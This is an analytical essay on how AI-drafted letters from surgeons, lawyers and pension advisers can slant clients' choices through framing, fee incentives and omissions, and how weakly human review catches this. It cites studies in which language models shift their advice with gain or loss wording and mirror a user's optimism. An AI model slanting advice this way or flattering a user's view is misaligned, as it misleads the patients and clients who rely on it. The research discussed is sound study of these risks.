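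In the framing experiment, participants imagined that a car accident had cost them $28,000 in medical bills and damage to their car. They would win either $10,000 or $28,000 at trial, depending on how the judge read an insurance clause, and the insurer had offered $21,000. Some learned that their health insurance had already paid $14,000 in medical bills and the car was worth the other $14,000, so the offer would pay for a replacement car and leave $7,000 over. Others learned that the medical bills came to $4,000 and the car to $24,000, so the offer would leave them $3,000 short of replacing the car. In the first group, 90% said they would probably or definitely accept the offer, compared with 64% in the second.

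This is weaker evidence about wording than it looks, because the two groups were in different financial positions and their answers could reasonably differ, as Gilliland and Dunn (2008) pointed out in *Decision making in civil disputes*. Those positions depended on what the client's car was worth, which an AI tool can't change.

Gilliland and Dunn therefore changed only the wording. They gave 170 psychology students four disputes over $20,000, each with a 50% chance of winning, no legal costs and a settlement offer of $10,000. A plaintiff who accepted would "receive" $10,000 in compensation in the gain version and "lose" $10,000 in income in the loss version. Students playing the plaintiff accepted 77% of the time in the gain version and 49% in the loss version. Among those playing the defendant, acceptance fell about as much, from 70% to 43%.

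A second experiment with 408 students gave similar results for plaintiffs, 75% and 50%. This time the researchers also asked the students to estimate the odds themselves. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, even though a lawyer in the story had put the chance of winning at 50%. The wording shifted the estimates slightly, with plaintiffs who read about gains putting their chance of losing at 52.7% on average and those who read about losses putting it at 48.9%.

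From these answers Gilliland and Dunn estimated how the students valued the money. A gain of 10,000 was worth 63.4% as much to them as a gain of 20,000, and a loss of 10,000 was 47.5% as bad as a loss of 20,000. If people take probabilities at face value, a typical student would settle when the chance of losing is above these levels:

- gain wording: 1 − 0.634 = 36.6%
- loss wording: 47.5%

A student who thought the chance of losing was 40% would therefore tend to take the offer in one version and refuse it in the other. One who thought it was 70% would settle in both.

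The second threshold is close to 50%, where it would be for a person who simply compared averages. So the loss wording left these students roughly neutral about risk, while the gain wording made them cautious. Prospect theory would have predicted that the loss wording made them reckless instead. This result counts against the assumption that "giving up 60,000" must be the distorting description.

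The participants were students with an average age under 20, and they had nothing at stake. The researchers also told them to ignore legal costs and the moral side of the dispute, which real clients seldom do. Real clients can also question their lawyer. But the gap of 25 to 28 percentage points could be much smaller among real clients and still matter.

### Lawyers who change their clients' minds

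In a later article, *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement*, Guthrie and Korobkin studied what lawyers add to these decisions. Their experiments suggested that lawyers compare a settlement with a trial more as economists assume people do, by weighing the expected results, and that this may be one reason why most lawsuits settle. They concluded that moving clients towards this way of thinking makes disputes more efficient when the client is making a cognitive error, but not when the client has different preferences or wants something else from the case.

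Suppose the client refuses a settlement offer of 40,000 because it feels like losing 60,000. The lawyer can fairly point out that the client doesn't have the 60,000 and may never get it. But if the client refuses because a public verdict matters more to them than the money, they haven't made a mistake. A lawyer who writes to them as if they had is overriding an objective that Rule 1.2 leaves to the client.

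The two clients are hard to tell apart, since both might write back "I'm not letting them off for 40,000", so the lawyer has to ask the client why. An AI tool that receives only the figures and a request for a letter recommending settlement will probably treat the case as a matter of money, because it has been told about nothing else. A lawyer who is keen to finish the case may also find it convenient to decide that the client is making a cognitive error.

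Framing affects lawyers too. Belton, Thomson and Dhami (2014), in *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement*, gave lawyers and other professionals a claim worded in gains or in losses. Both groups were much more likely to settle when the claim was worded in gains. The lawyers were more likely to consider the expected value of the case, and there was some evidence that the wording affected them less, but the difference between the groups was smaller than earlier studies had found. The wording can therefore sway a lawyer reviewing "40,000 for certain", much as it can sway the surgeon reviewing "90 survive".

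### The settlement letter and the lawyer's fee

In the invented case, going to trial is worth 0.5 × 100,000 − 15,000 = 35,000 on average, against an offer of 40,000. An AI tool could word the choice in either of these ways:

> The other side has offered 40,000. If you accept, that money is certain. If you refuse, there is an even chance that you will receive nothing and still owe 15,000 in costs.

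> You have claimed 100,000. If you accept this offer, you will be giving up 60,000, and no judge will ever hear your case. We have an even chance of winning the full amount.

Both letters are accurate, but each leaves out something the client needs to know. The first doesn't mention what the client could win. The second omits the costs, and "giving up 60,000" treats the best possible result as money the client already owns. Neither mentions that the lawyer takes a third, so a client who accepts "40,000 for certain" will keep 26,667.

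The lawyer may have set the client's reference point months before writing to them about an offer. The Jury Expert (2015), a magazine about trials, describes a plaintiff who has heard "you have a million dollar case!" and then sees a settlement of 700,000 as a loss of 300,000. If a lawyer won the client's business by talking about 100,000, an offer of 40,000 will already look poor, and one neutral letter may not change that.

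The fee adds a pull of its own. Let p be the chance of winning. Counting only money, and only averages:

- The client does better at trial if 66,667p − 15,000 > 26,667, which means p above 62.5%.
- The lawyer earns a larger fee from a trial if 33,333p > 13,333, which means p above 40%.

At 50%, the client does better by settling, but a trial would bring the lawyer a larger average fee. A lawyer with few other cases has a reason to send the second letter.

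But if a trial needs 60 more hours of work, the extra 3,333 comes to about 56 an hour. A lawyer who could earn 200 an hour on other cases would need an extra 12,000 to make the trial worthwhile, and the average fee doesn't rise by that much until p reaches 76%. At 50%, this lawyer does better by settling, and so does the client on average. In a stronger case, at 70%, the client would end up with an average of 31,667 from a trial, 5,000 more than from the offer, but the lawyer would still do better by settling. The wording "40,000 for certain" would then help the lawyer at the client's expense, and the client couldn't tell, because it is just as true at 70% as at 50%.

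The estimated chance of winning may matter more than the framing. On these figures, a client who cares only about the average outcome should settle at 60% and go to trial at 65%, and few lawyers can predict a verdict to within five points. A lawyer who rounds 65% down to 60% changes the recommendation from trial to settlement, even if the wording is neutral. The AI tool can have a similar effect by replacing "about 65%" with "a real risk of losing".

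A lawyer's incentives depend on how they charge. A lawyer who bills by the hour usually earns more if the case continues and, under *Formal Opinion 512*, may also bill for time spent reviewing an AI draft. A lawyer paid a percentage earns nothing extra by reading the draft carefully.

The Model Rules allow percentage fees in most civil cases if the client signs a written agreement. It must give the percentage and show whether the lawyer takes it before or after expenses. So the client will have seen the fee, but probably not what it does to the lawyer's incentives. A better letter would put the client's own figures side by side:

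> If you accept, you will keep 26,667. If you go to trial, I think you are equally likely to keep 51,667 or lose 15,000. I would take the offer, mainly because you told me you could not afford to lose. My fee would be 13,333 if you settle, and either 33,333 or nothing if you go to trial.

### An annuity as income or as an investment

Economists have long wondered why so few people buy annuities, which provide an income for life and so protect against running out of money in old age. In *Why Don't People Insure Late-Life Consumption?*, Brown, Kling, Mullainathan and Wrobel (2008) suggested that part of the reason is how people think about annuities. They told Americans aged 50 and over about imaginary men with different retirement arrangements, and asked which man had made the better choice.

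In one version, the man with the annuity could spend $650 a month for life, and the payments would stop when he died. In the other, he had invested $100,000 in an account that earned $650 a month for life, he couldn't withdraw the money, and the investment would be worth nothing when he died. The payments were identical, but 72% preferred the annuity to a savings account when the description was about spending, compared with only 21% when it was about investing.

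That 51-point gap is about twice the size of the one in the settlement experiments. Some of it probably comes from emphasis, because only the investment version drew attention to 100,000 dollars disappearing. The participants were also judging a stranger's choice, which is easier than giving up their own savings.

In *Framing and Claiming*, Brown, Kapteyn and Mitchell (2016) tested wording closer to the pension adviser's second sentence. Americans can start their state pension early or wait for larger monthly payments. A common way to explain the choice is to calculate the age at which the larger payments make up for the payments missed by waiting. This break-even explanation presents the decision as a bet on living past that age. In a randomized experiment, it made people intend to claim earlier than other descriptions of the same benefits did.

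### The pension letter and the adviser's fee

The pension adviser's tool could tell the client "12,000 a year for life" or "you must reach 81 years and 8 months to get your money back". The experiments suggest that many more clients would buy an annuity after reading the first wording. The adviser earns 1% a year only on money in the fund, and so has a financial reason to prefer the second. Unlike with the lawyer's percentage, that reason is the same whatever the client's prospects. Where insurers pay commission on annuities, as they commonly do in the United States, the adviser could have a financial reason to prefer the first.

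The break-even sentence sounds discouraging, though most 65-year-olds in Britain can expect to live past 81. It is also wrong in the annuity's favor, because it assumes that the client's 200,000 would otherwise earn nothing. Suppose instead that the fund grows by a steady rate r each year and the client takes out 12,000 at the end of every year. The number of years n before the money runs out is:

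n = −ln(1 − 200,000r ÷ 12,000) ÷ ln(1 + r)

If the fund grows by 3% a year after the adviser's fee, it lasts about 23 and a half years. The client would then have to live past 88, not 81, before the annuity paid out more than the fund could have. So the sentence's tone is slanted against the annuity, but its arithmetic favours the annuity by understating how long the client must live to come out ahead. A reviewer looking for only one kind of slant would miss the other.

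By the same formula, if the fund earned 4% and the client paid no fee, the money would last 28 years, until the client was 93. With a 1% fee, it would run out when the client was 88. Under these assumptions, "1% a year" and "about four and a half years of your income" describe the same charge, and advisers' letters nearly always use the percentage.

"12,000 a year for life" also leaves out a lot. By the time the client is 81, inflation of 2% a year would reduce the buying power of a fixed 12,000 to about 8,600 in today's money. A client who dies at 70 will have received 60,000 of the 200,000, and the family will get nothing. A client who lives to 90 will have received 300,000. A letter that gave those two totals, the effect of inflation and the adviser's own fee would let the client see what each choice involves, and it could still end with a recommendation.

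Field evidence suggests that advisers' pay affects what they recommend. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people posing as clients to advisers in the Boston area. The advisers tended to push actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even to visitors who already held a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. The advice was given in conversation, and the study measured what advisers recommended more than how they phrased it. Still, an adviser who believes in the more expensive product will probably ask an AI tool to explain its advantages, and will see nothing wrong with the result.

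### American rules on financial wording

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, regulates their written communications under Rule 2210. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a text sent to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication", which a qualified supervisor must normally approve before use. A text sent to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which firms can supervise in other ways. A letter to one pension client is correspondence, so it doesn't need prior approval.

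The content standards apply to both. Firms' communications must be fair and balanced, and may not contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29* adds that they must provide a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and must not omit a material fact if the omission would make them misleading. A letter that says only "You must reach 81 years and 8 months to get your money back" about the annuity is hardly balanced, even though the statement isn't false. Firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

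AI drafting makes it harder to apply the 25-customer line between correspondence and retail communications. A firm's standing prompt may produce the same slanted paragraph for 200 clients, each time with a different name and a few personal details. These could be 200 pieces of correspondence, or one retail communication that a supervisor should have approved. FINRA acknowledges that firms find the approval rule hard to apply to AI-generated text. In July 2026 it proposed letting firms decide, according to risk, which retail communications need approval in advance. Firms would consider, among other factors, whether a text appears tailored to a particular person.

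The same proposal would delete a requirement that retail communications containing a recommendation disclose whether the person who prepared them has a financial interest in the security. FINRA would rely instead on the general duty to be fair and balanced. The requirement wouldn't have helped the pension client much, since it doesn't cover a letter to one person and an adviser's yearly fee is a different kind of interest. But replacing it with a general standard would give firms more discretion over what to mention and AI tools fewer definite instructions to follow.

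A rule change on forecasts raises the same problem. In October 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved an amendment that lets brokerage firms show projected returns in more situations. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that firms must have procedures to make sure that a projection suits its audience, must explain its assumptions and risks, and must keep records of its source. The projections are meant for investors with the resources and expertise to judge them, and firms generally can't send them to the public.

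FINRA had dropped a requirement to disclose whether the projected figures are net of fees. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objected that customers "absolutely should know that". The pension case supports the objection, because a projection in which the fund lasts until the client is 93 looks much better than one in which it lasts until 88, and the only difference is the adviser's fee. A firm that hid the fee could still be in breach of FINRA's general standards, but the client would first have to notice the omission.

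Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires a broker who recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer to act in the customer's best interest, without putting the broker's own interest first. The broker must also disclose material conflicts of interest in writing. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends partly on whether it could reasonably be seen as a call to action that would influence the customer to trade. A broker therefore can't safely avoid the rule by leaving out the words "I recommend" if the message's framing still encourages the customer to trade.

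The American rules depend on the adviser and the product. An adviser who charges 1% of assets a year is often a registered investment adviser, who owes clients a fiduciary duty under federal law. A simple lifetime annuity is usually an insurance product under state law. Two advisers could therefore send the same AI-drafted letter and answer to different regulators.

### The Consumer Duty in Britain

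British rules focus more on how a message affects the reader. Under the Consumer Duty, which the FCA began to apply in July 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Their communications must equip customers to make informed decisions, and firms must test important communications where appropriate.

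The FCA's guidance includes an example of bad faith that is very close to steering, in which a firm exploits customers' emotions or behavioral biases to mislead them or create demand for a product. An adviser who asked an AI tool to "make the annuity sound like a gamble" would have trouble explaining the request. It would be harder to prove bad faith from a single letter. A firm can test the sentence about reaching 81 years and 8 months by asking clients afterwards what they think the annuity does, and it can check whether nearly all its clients choose the option that pays the firm a yearly fee. Either check could reveal a slant that nobody would notice when reading the letters one at a time.

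The FCA proposed in June 2026 to clarify the Consumer Duty and reduce duplication, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA slashes reporting complexity in Consumer Duty overhaul* (2026). Related proposals would take firms with non-UK clients out of the Duty's scope, but it would still cover British pension advice to clients overseas, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA looks to reduce Consumer Duty wholesale and non-UK burden* (2026).

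A bigger change for letters like the pension adviser's came on December 2, 2026, when the FCA published final rules on pension and investment advice. The rules, set out in *PS26/27* (2026), make it easier for firms to give advice of limited scope and to offer different levels of ongoing service. They take effect on June 2, 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). In *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026), the FCA predicts that firms will be able to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people.

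Many of those people now get no advice, so narrower advice may well leave them better off. But a letter's scope can influence the client more than its wording does. If the adviser treats the client's question as "how should I invest my 200,000?", the answer can be accurate and balanced without mentioning an annuity. The adviser would also keep the yearly fee. The Consumer Duty would still apply to that choice of scope, and a firm that let an AI tool define the question would have to justify the result.

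### How the three professions differ

| | Surgeon | Lawyer | Pension adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the goal | Usually both assume it is recovery, though the patient may have other priorities | The client, under Rule 1.2 | The client, often with the adviser's help in putting it into figures |
| What the client sees of the fee | Often nothing, especially if the hospital gains and the surgeon doesn't | The percentage, but not what the lawyer's time is worth elsewhere | The yearly percentage, but seldom its cost over a retirement |
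| Persuading one's own client | Recommending treatment is part of the job | Candid advice is part of the job, and one-sided argument is for opponents | Selling is often part of the job, within the duties above |

Steering a client, like nudging a patient, is riskier when the professional doesn't know what the person wants. A pension client may care about security, flexibility or leaving something to the children, and these aims call for different products. An AI tool that isn't told the client's aims has to guess, and it will probably guess a financial aim because its instructions contain figures.

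Lawyers also face a risk that doctors mostly don't, because as advocates they legitimately spend much of their time writing one-sided letters to the other side. If they use the same AI tool and similar prompts for clients, those messages may be one-sided too. "Make the strongest case for settling at 40,000" is a normal instruction for a letter to an opponent, who has a lawyer to answer it. When the letter goes to a client, the lawyer sending it is the person who is supposed to point out the weaknesses in that case.

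Like the surgeon, a lawyer can still recommend openly, and should do so forcefully if they think the client is about to make a disastrous mistake. Financial advisers can also recommend openly, but their clients have more reason to be wary, because the adviser may be selling what they recommend. A client who knows this can discount the enthusiasm in a salesman's letter, but that is harder when an AI drafts the letter in the calm tone of an impartial explanation.

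### The lack of documented cases

No published court decision, disciplinary ruling or field study seems to address an AI-drafted letter that slanted a client's choice of settlement or pension. The well-known AI cases in law concern documents that lawyers filed in court. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers submitted a brief citing fake decisions generated by ChatGPT.

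Cases like that come to light because an opponent and a judge read the brief and look up the citations. A lawyer's advice to a client is normally confidential, so nobody on the other side reads it, and an accurate but slanted letter contains no invented decision to find. Brokerage firms have to keep their correspondence, so a regulator could search it for repeated phrases, though the prompts used to draft the letters would reveal more. The client is in the worst position to discover the slant. Someone who accepted 40,000 after reading that it was certain never saw the other letter, and has little reason to suspect that there could have been one.

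## How slant enters a draft and survives review

A slanted letter reaches a client only if the AI tool produces it and the professional lets it through. The surgeon who asks for a message that will "help her say yes" slants it on purpose. But in the second version of that case, the surgeon asked only for an explanation, and the draft still gave only the survival figure. Several studies from 2026 suggest how this can happen.

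### The wording of the request

A model's answer can depend on how someone words the question, even when the prompt includes the evidence. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in positive or negative terms, such as "Is X safe for Y?" or "Is X dangerous for Y?" Another model then classified what each answer implied about the treatment's effect.

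When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%, which lowers the odds of agreement by about a fifth. The effect is clear but small compared with the existing disagreement. Nearly a quarter of the pairs conflicted even when the wording stayed the same, so if a surgeon receives an optimistic draft, chance may be more responsible than the wording of the request.

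The effect was larger in longer conversations. Yun and colleagues wrote four-message exchanges in which the patient began by asking how effective a treatment was, mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, and ended by thanking the model for its advice. Agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7% in these exchanges, and from 75.4% to 72.4% for single questions. A professional who asks for one revision after another may see a similar effect.

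The study measured whether the conclusions matched, not whether they leaned the way the question did. They probably did, given models' known tendency to agree with the user, but these figures don't establish it. The models also answered patients directly, in about 150 words based on trial summaries, whereas a drafting tool writes for a doctor and usually has the patient's records.

The paired answers overlapped almost as much in the trials and figures they cited when the question's wording changed as when it didn't. A doctor who checked a draft's citations would therefore have had little warning that its conclusion depended on how the question was worded. In a hospital's messaging system, the model also receives the patient's own message. If she writes "My friend said this operation worked great", the draft may repeat her optimism in a reply sent under her surgeon's name.

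### Gains and losses in the figures

The figures a professional supplies can also frame the request. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on high-stakes requests for advice in which the same probability appeared as a gain or as a loss. According to a summary in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), the wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than outright reversals. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the effect.

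If a drafting tool behaved the same way, a surgeon who typed "90% survival" might get a firm recommendation to operate, while one who typed "10% mortality" might get a paragraph about how personal the decision is. Neither surgeon would see anything wrong with the draft.

Chandramouli and Gernand's own experiment was closer to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Six models made 11,519 choices about something at risk, such as 600 people or a $600,000 reserve fund. They could save a third of it for certain or take a gamble that would save all of it or nothing. In some runs, a model first chose up to four of seven "cards" to read. Each card had a line about both options on a topic such as cost, timing or the worst case. The table shows the share of choices that went to the safe option.

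| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap in points, no cards | Gap in points, up to four cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

Without cards, four of the six models showed a bigger gap than the 50 points between Tversky and Kahneman's two groups of students. The cards shrank the gap in every model but one. But most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a separate reason to choose the safe option, so the smaller gap may not mean that information protects a model from framing. One card also described outcomes as saved and another as lost, so a model that opened both had in effect seen both frames.

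This is weak evidence about drafted messages, because the models only had to answer A or B, and all six are older models that answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A hospital that uses a reasoning model may see little of this effect, but one that drafts thousands of replies a day has a reason to prefer a faster, cheaper model.

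But a model can pass on a frame even when the frame doesn't change its own recommendation. Suppose the surgeon types "90% survival", and the model would recommend the operation whether it received the survival rate or the death rate. It may still write only "90 of 100 patients survive", because that is the figure it has.

### Mentioning the patient's values

Two patients with the same odds may want different things, so a good draft should change with the patient's values. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two cases, one from cancer care and one from cardiology. Each case included either no stated patient preference or one of twelve, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models recommended a course of care and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

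All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated any. But their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu also describes this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match the paper's own index.) One model's ratings always moved in the direction the preference implied, while another's did so in only 62.5% of the tests.

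The models also differed when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of any preference in the study. If it holds up, a hospital's choice of model could affect a draft more than the patient's wishes do.

This result may well not hold up. Basu tested only two cases, once each per condition, and the models rated their own recommendations, so some of the difference may reflect how they use the scale. Nobody had established how far the recommendations should have moved. The cardiology patient, for example, had chest discomfort, which most doctors would investigate whatever the patient felt about side effects.

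The finding matters for review because a surgeon checking whether a draft respects the patient will probably look for the patient's stated values. A draft can open with "I know how much you want to be walking your dog again" and still give the same recommendation any other patient would get. Asking the model to list the patient's values before reasoning didn't help in Basu's test, and the average shift became slightly smaller. Having it score each treatment against those values increased the shift, but the increase could have been due to chance.

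### Questions that the draft doesn't ask

The surgeon can ask the patient what she wants, which AI drafts seem to do poorly. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 144,000 of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians. They then compared drafts with clinicians' replies on 700 other messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

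Three small models, given no special instructions, drafted replies to 300 messages that paid clinicians had answered without the usual time pressure. The drafts covered 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content had a match in the clinicians' replies. For broad themes, the figures were 74% and 49%, so the drafts often raised the right subjects but said different things about them. The models had particular trouble asking the patient for more information.

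Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to make some changes to her diet because of the drug. A physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

Dartmouth also reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. But the researchers estimated the editing by comparing texts, without timing anyone. Two good clinicians can answer the same message differently, so not every mismatch is a fault. The 7% also comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

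A draft can steer a patient by leaving out a question, even if none of its sentences is slanted. For example, a surgeon's draft might explain an operation, recommend it and offer two dates. Nothing in it is false, but because it doesn't ask "What worries you most about the operation?", the patient has to raise any doubts without being invited to.

### Errors that doctors miss

Physicians mostly expect to catch any problems with a draft when they review it. For *When AI Writes Back*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians who had used Epic's drafting tool at an academic health center in California. Most had no ethical concerns as long as they kept what the researchers call "ultimate power" over the message. One compared approving a draft to signing off on a trainee's reply. Another worried that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click".

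Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

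The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the error in about 67%, so they must have edited roughly another 22% to 32% and left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as properly reviewed would misclassify these.

This was a small simulation, and doctors may read more carefully when the patient is their own. Human review works better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note usually remembers the appointment it describes. But one-sided letters work largely by leaving things out, and the same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

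### How much of a draft reaches the patient

Clinicians leave many AI drafts unused. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each of 919 replies, the clinician could start from the AI draft or from a blank page. They chose the draft 58% of the time and kept more than a tenth of it in 43% of those cases, or about a quarter of all replies. The first American pilots had much lower rates of use. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a rate of about 20%.

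When the Dutch clinicians kept a draft, their final messages contained a median of 86% of its words. Drafts they had mostly abandoned still shared 58% of their words with the final reply, compared with 16% when the clinician had started from a blank page. The researchers' two measures of similarity are hard to reconcile here, but the 58% figure suggests that some of a draft's wording can survive heavy editing.

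This similarity doesn't prove that the drafts changed what clinicians would have written, because clinicians presumably kept the drafts that already said what they wanted to say. An older study by Chen and colleagues (2024), at Mass General Brigham in Boston, also found that the replies doctors produced with AI help resembled the AI drafts. According to TechTarget, the researchers concluded that clinicians still had to review the messages and add instructions for patients.

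The Dutch clinicians couldn't see the prompts behind the drafts, and an agreement with Epic prevented the researchers from publishing them. A clinician there who noticed that the drafts kept suggesting appointments could not have found out whether an instruction like the one Emory deleted was the cause.

Suppose that a hospital's standing prompt slants 1,000 drafts. If clinicians use them as the Dutch clinicians did, about 250 messages will keep a substantial part of the draft. If the clinicians then miss the slant as often as the doctors in Biro's study missed errors, about 165 slanted messages will go out. This is only an illustration, since it combines two unrelated studies and assumes that slant is as hard to spot as error. On these numbers, clinicians would stop about 750 slanted drafts by ignoring them and only about 85 by reading them carefully.

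Clinicians will probably keep more drafts as the drafts improve. If they kept 800 of the 1,000 drafts and read them no more carefully, about 530 slanted messages would go out. A better model would make fewer errors, but it would also follow a slanted instruction more skillfully.

### What clinicians change

When clinicians do edit, they seem to work mainly on the medical content and the logistics. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a 2026 study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message. Changes to scheduling took less time each but were so frequent that they took the most time overall.

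More detailed evidence comes from AI-written clinical notes, which record an appointment for the patient's file. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared 200 notes before and after editing by 73 clinicians and sorted the changes into 713 passages. A passage could count under several headings:

- tests, procedures and orders: 40.0%
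- symptoms: 30.3%
- medication: 27.3%
- diagnoses: 25.9%
- degree of certainty, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to": 4.1%
- empathy, rapport or politeness: 3.1%

Language and style together came to 7.2%, so clinicians changed facts far more often than wording. The wording may have needed less correction, and notes are mainly for other clinicians, who want the right dose and care little about warmth, so the figure doesn't show that reviewers overlook wording, especially in messages to patients. Because the sample contained only edited notes, it also can't show how often clinicians approve a note unchanged. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, among 960 AI-written notes, doctors left 14.9% untouched and changed a median of 9.0% of the words.

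In that study, the average share of words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. How much review protects a patient may depend mostly on which doctor she has.

The low figure for certainty is the most relevant to the lawyer's case, where a phrase like "a real risk of losing" could determine the client's answer. Nobody seems to have counted how often lawyers or financial advisers change such phrases in AI drafts.

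### The writer's own opinion

A draft may also change the view that its reviewer checks it against. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

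Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As participants wrote, an AI tool suggested sentence endings that favored one side. Their attitudes shifted towards that side, even when they didn't accept the suggestions. The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no real difference.

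In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues looked at how this happens. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and analyzed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment. Writers would normally search their memory for something to say, but with the AI tool they read a suggestion and decided whether they agreed with it. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers who had seen suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, including in the text they wrote themselves.

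One participant in Bhat and colleagues' study had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggestions critical of it because "they weren't wrong". A surgeon who checks "90 of 100 patients survive" against the records is also testing only for accuracy, and a slanted but accurate sentence will always pass that test. Participants also felt fully in control because they could always change the text later. The physicians Hu and colleagues interviewed gave much the same reason for feeling comfortable with AI drafts.

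It is unclear whether this would happen to experts writing about their own field. The participants were members of the public, many of whom may not have had firm opinions on standardized testing. A surgeon who has done an operation hundreds of times has far more knowledge to weigh against a suggestion. Surgeons also usually read a complete draft instead of seeing phrases appear as they write. That might weaken the effect, since the surgeon may decide what to say before opening the draft, or strengthen it, since a complete draft sets the order of the whole letter at once.

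Expertise did little to reduce the effect of framing on the physicians in McNeil's study or the lawyers in Belton's. But those experiments tested how experts respond to framing in what they read, not whether writing with a biased tool changes what they believe.

Drafts seem less likely to shift an expert's opinion of the operation than their sense of what the message needs to cover. After reading fifty drafts that put recovery first and mention the risk of death briefly, a surgeon may come to see this as the normal way to write to patients. This is a guess, but it fits Bhat's finding that suggestions influenced which topics people wrote about. Even a small change in belief could matter when a decision is close, as it is for the lawyer estimating the odds at trial.

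### Does slant get through more easily than error?

Experiments and hospital records provide fairly good evidence that doctors approve AI drafts containing errors, and that when they use a draft, the reply they send stays close to it. It is reasonable to infer that slant gets through review more easily than error, but no study cited here tested that.

Slant may be harder for a reviewer to catch than a factual error. A doctor can check a dose against the patient's chart, but no record shows which paragraph should come first. A slanted draft may also contain nothing false, and the problem is often something it leaves out. Finally, the framing may sway the reviewer as well as the patient, whereas a wrong dose doesn't make the reviewer more likely to accept it.

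There are also reasons to doubt that reviewers miss slant more often than errors. Biro's doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, so they couldn't do much worse with slant. Professionals often have strong views about tone, and a doctor who would never write "I would not let you down now" may delete that sentence faster than they would notice a wrong date. A consistent slant also recurs from draft to draft. Some physicians in an early trial noticed how often the drafts pushed visits, probably because they had read so many. So reviewers may be worse at catching slant in one letter but better at catching it across a hundred, provided the same person reads them all and has someone to report it to.

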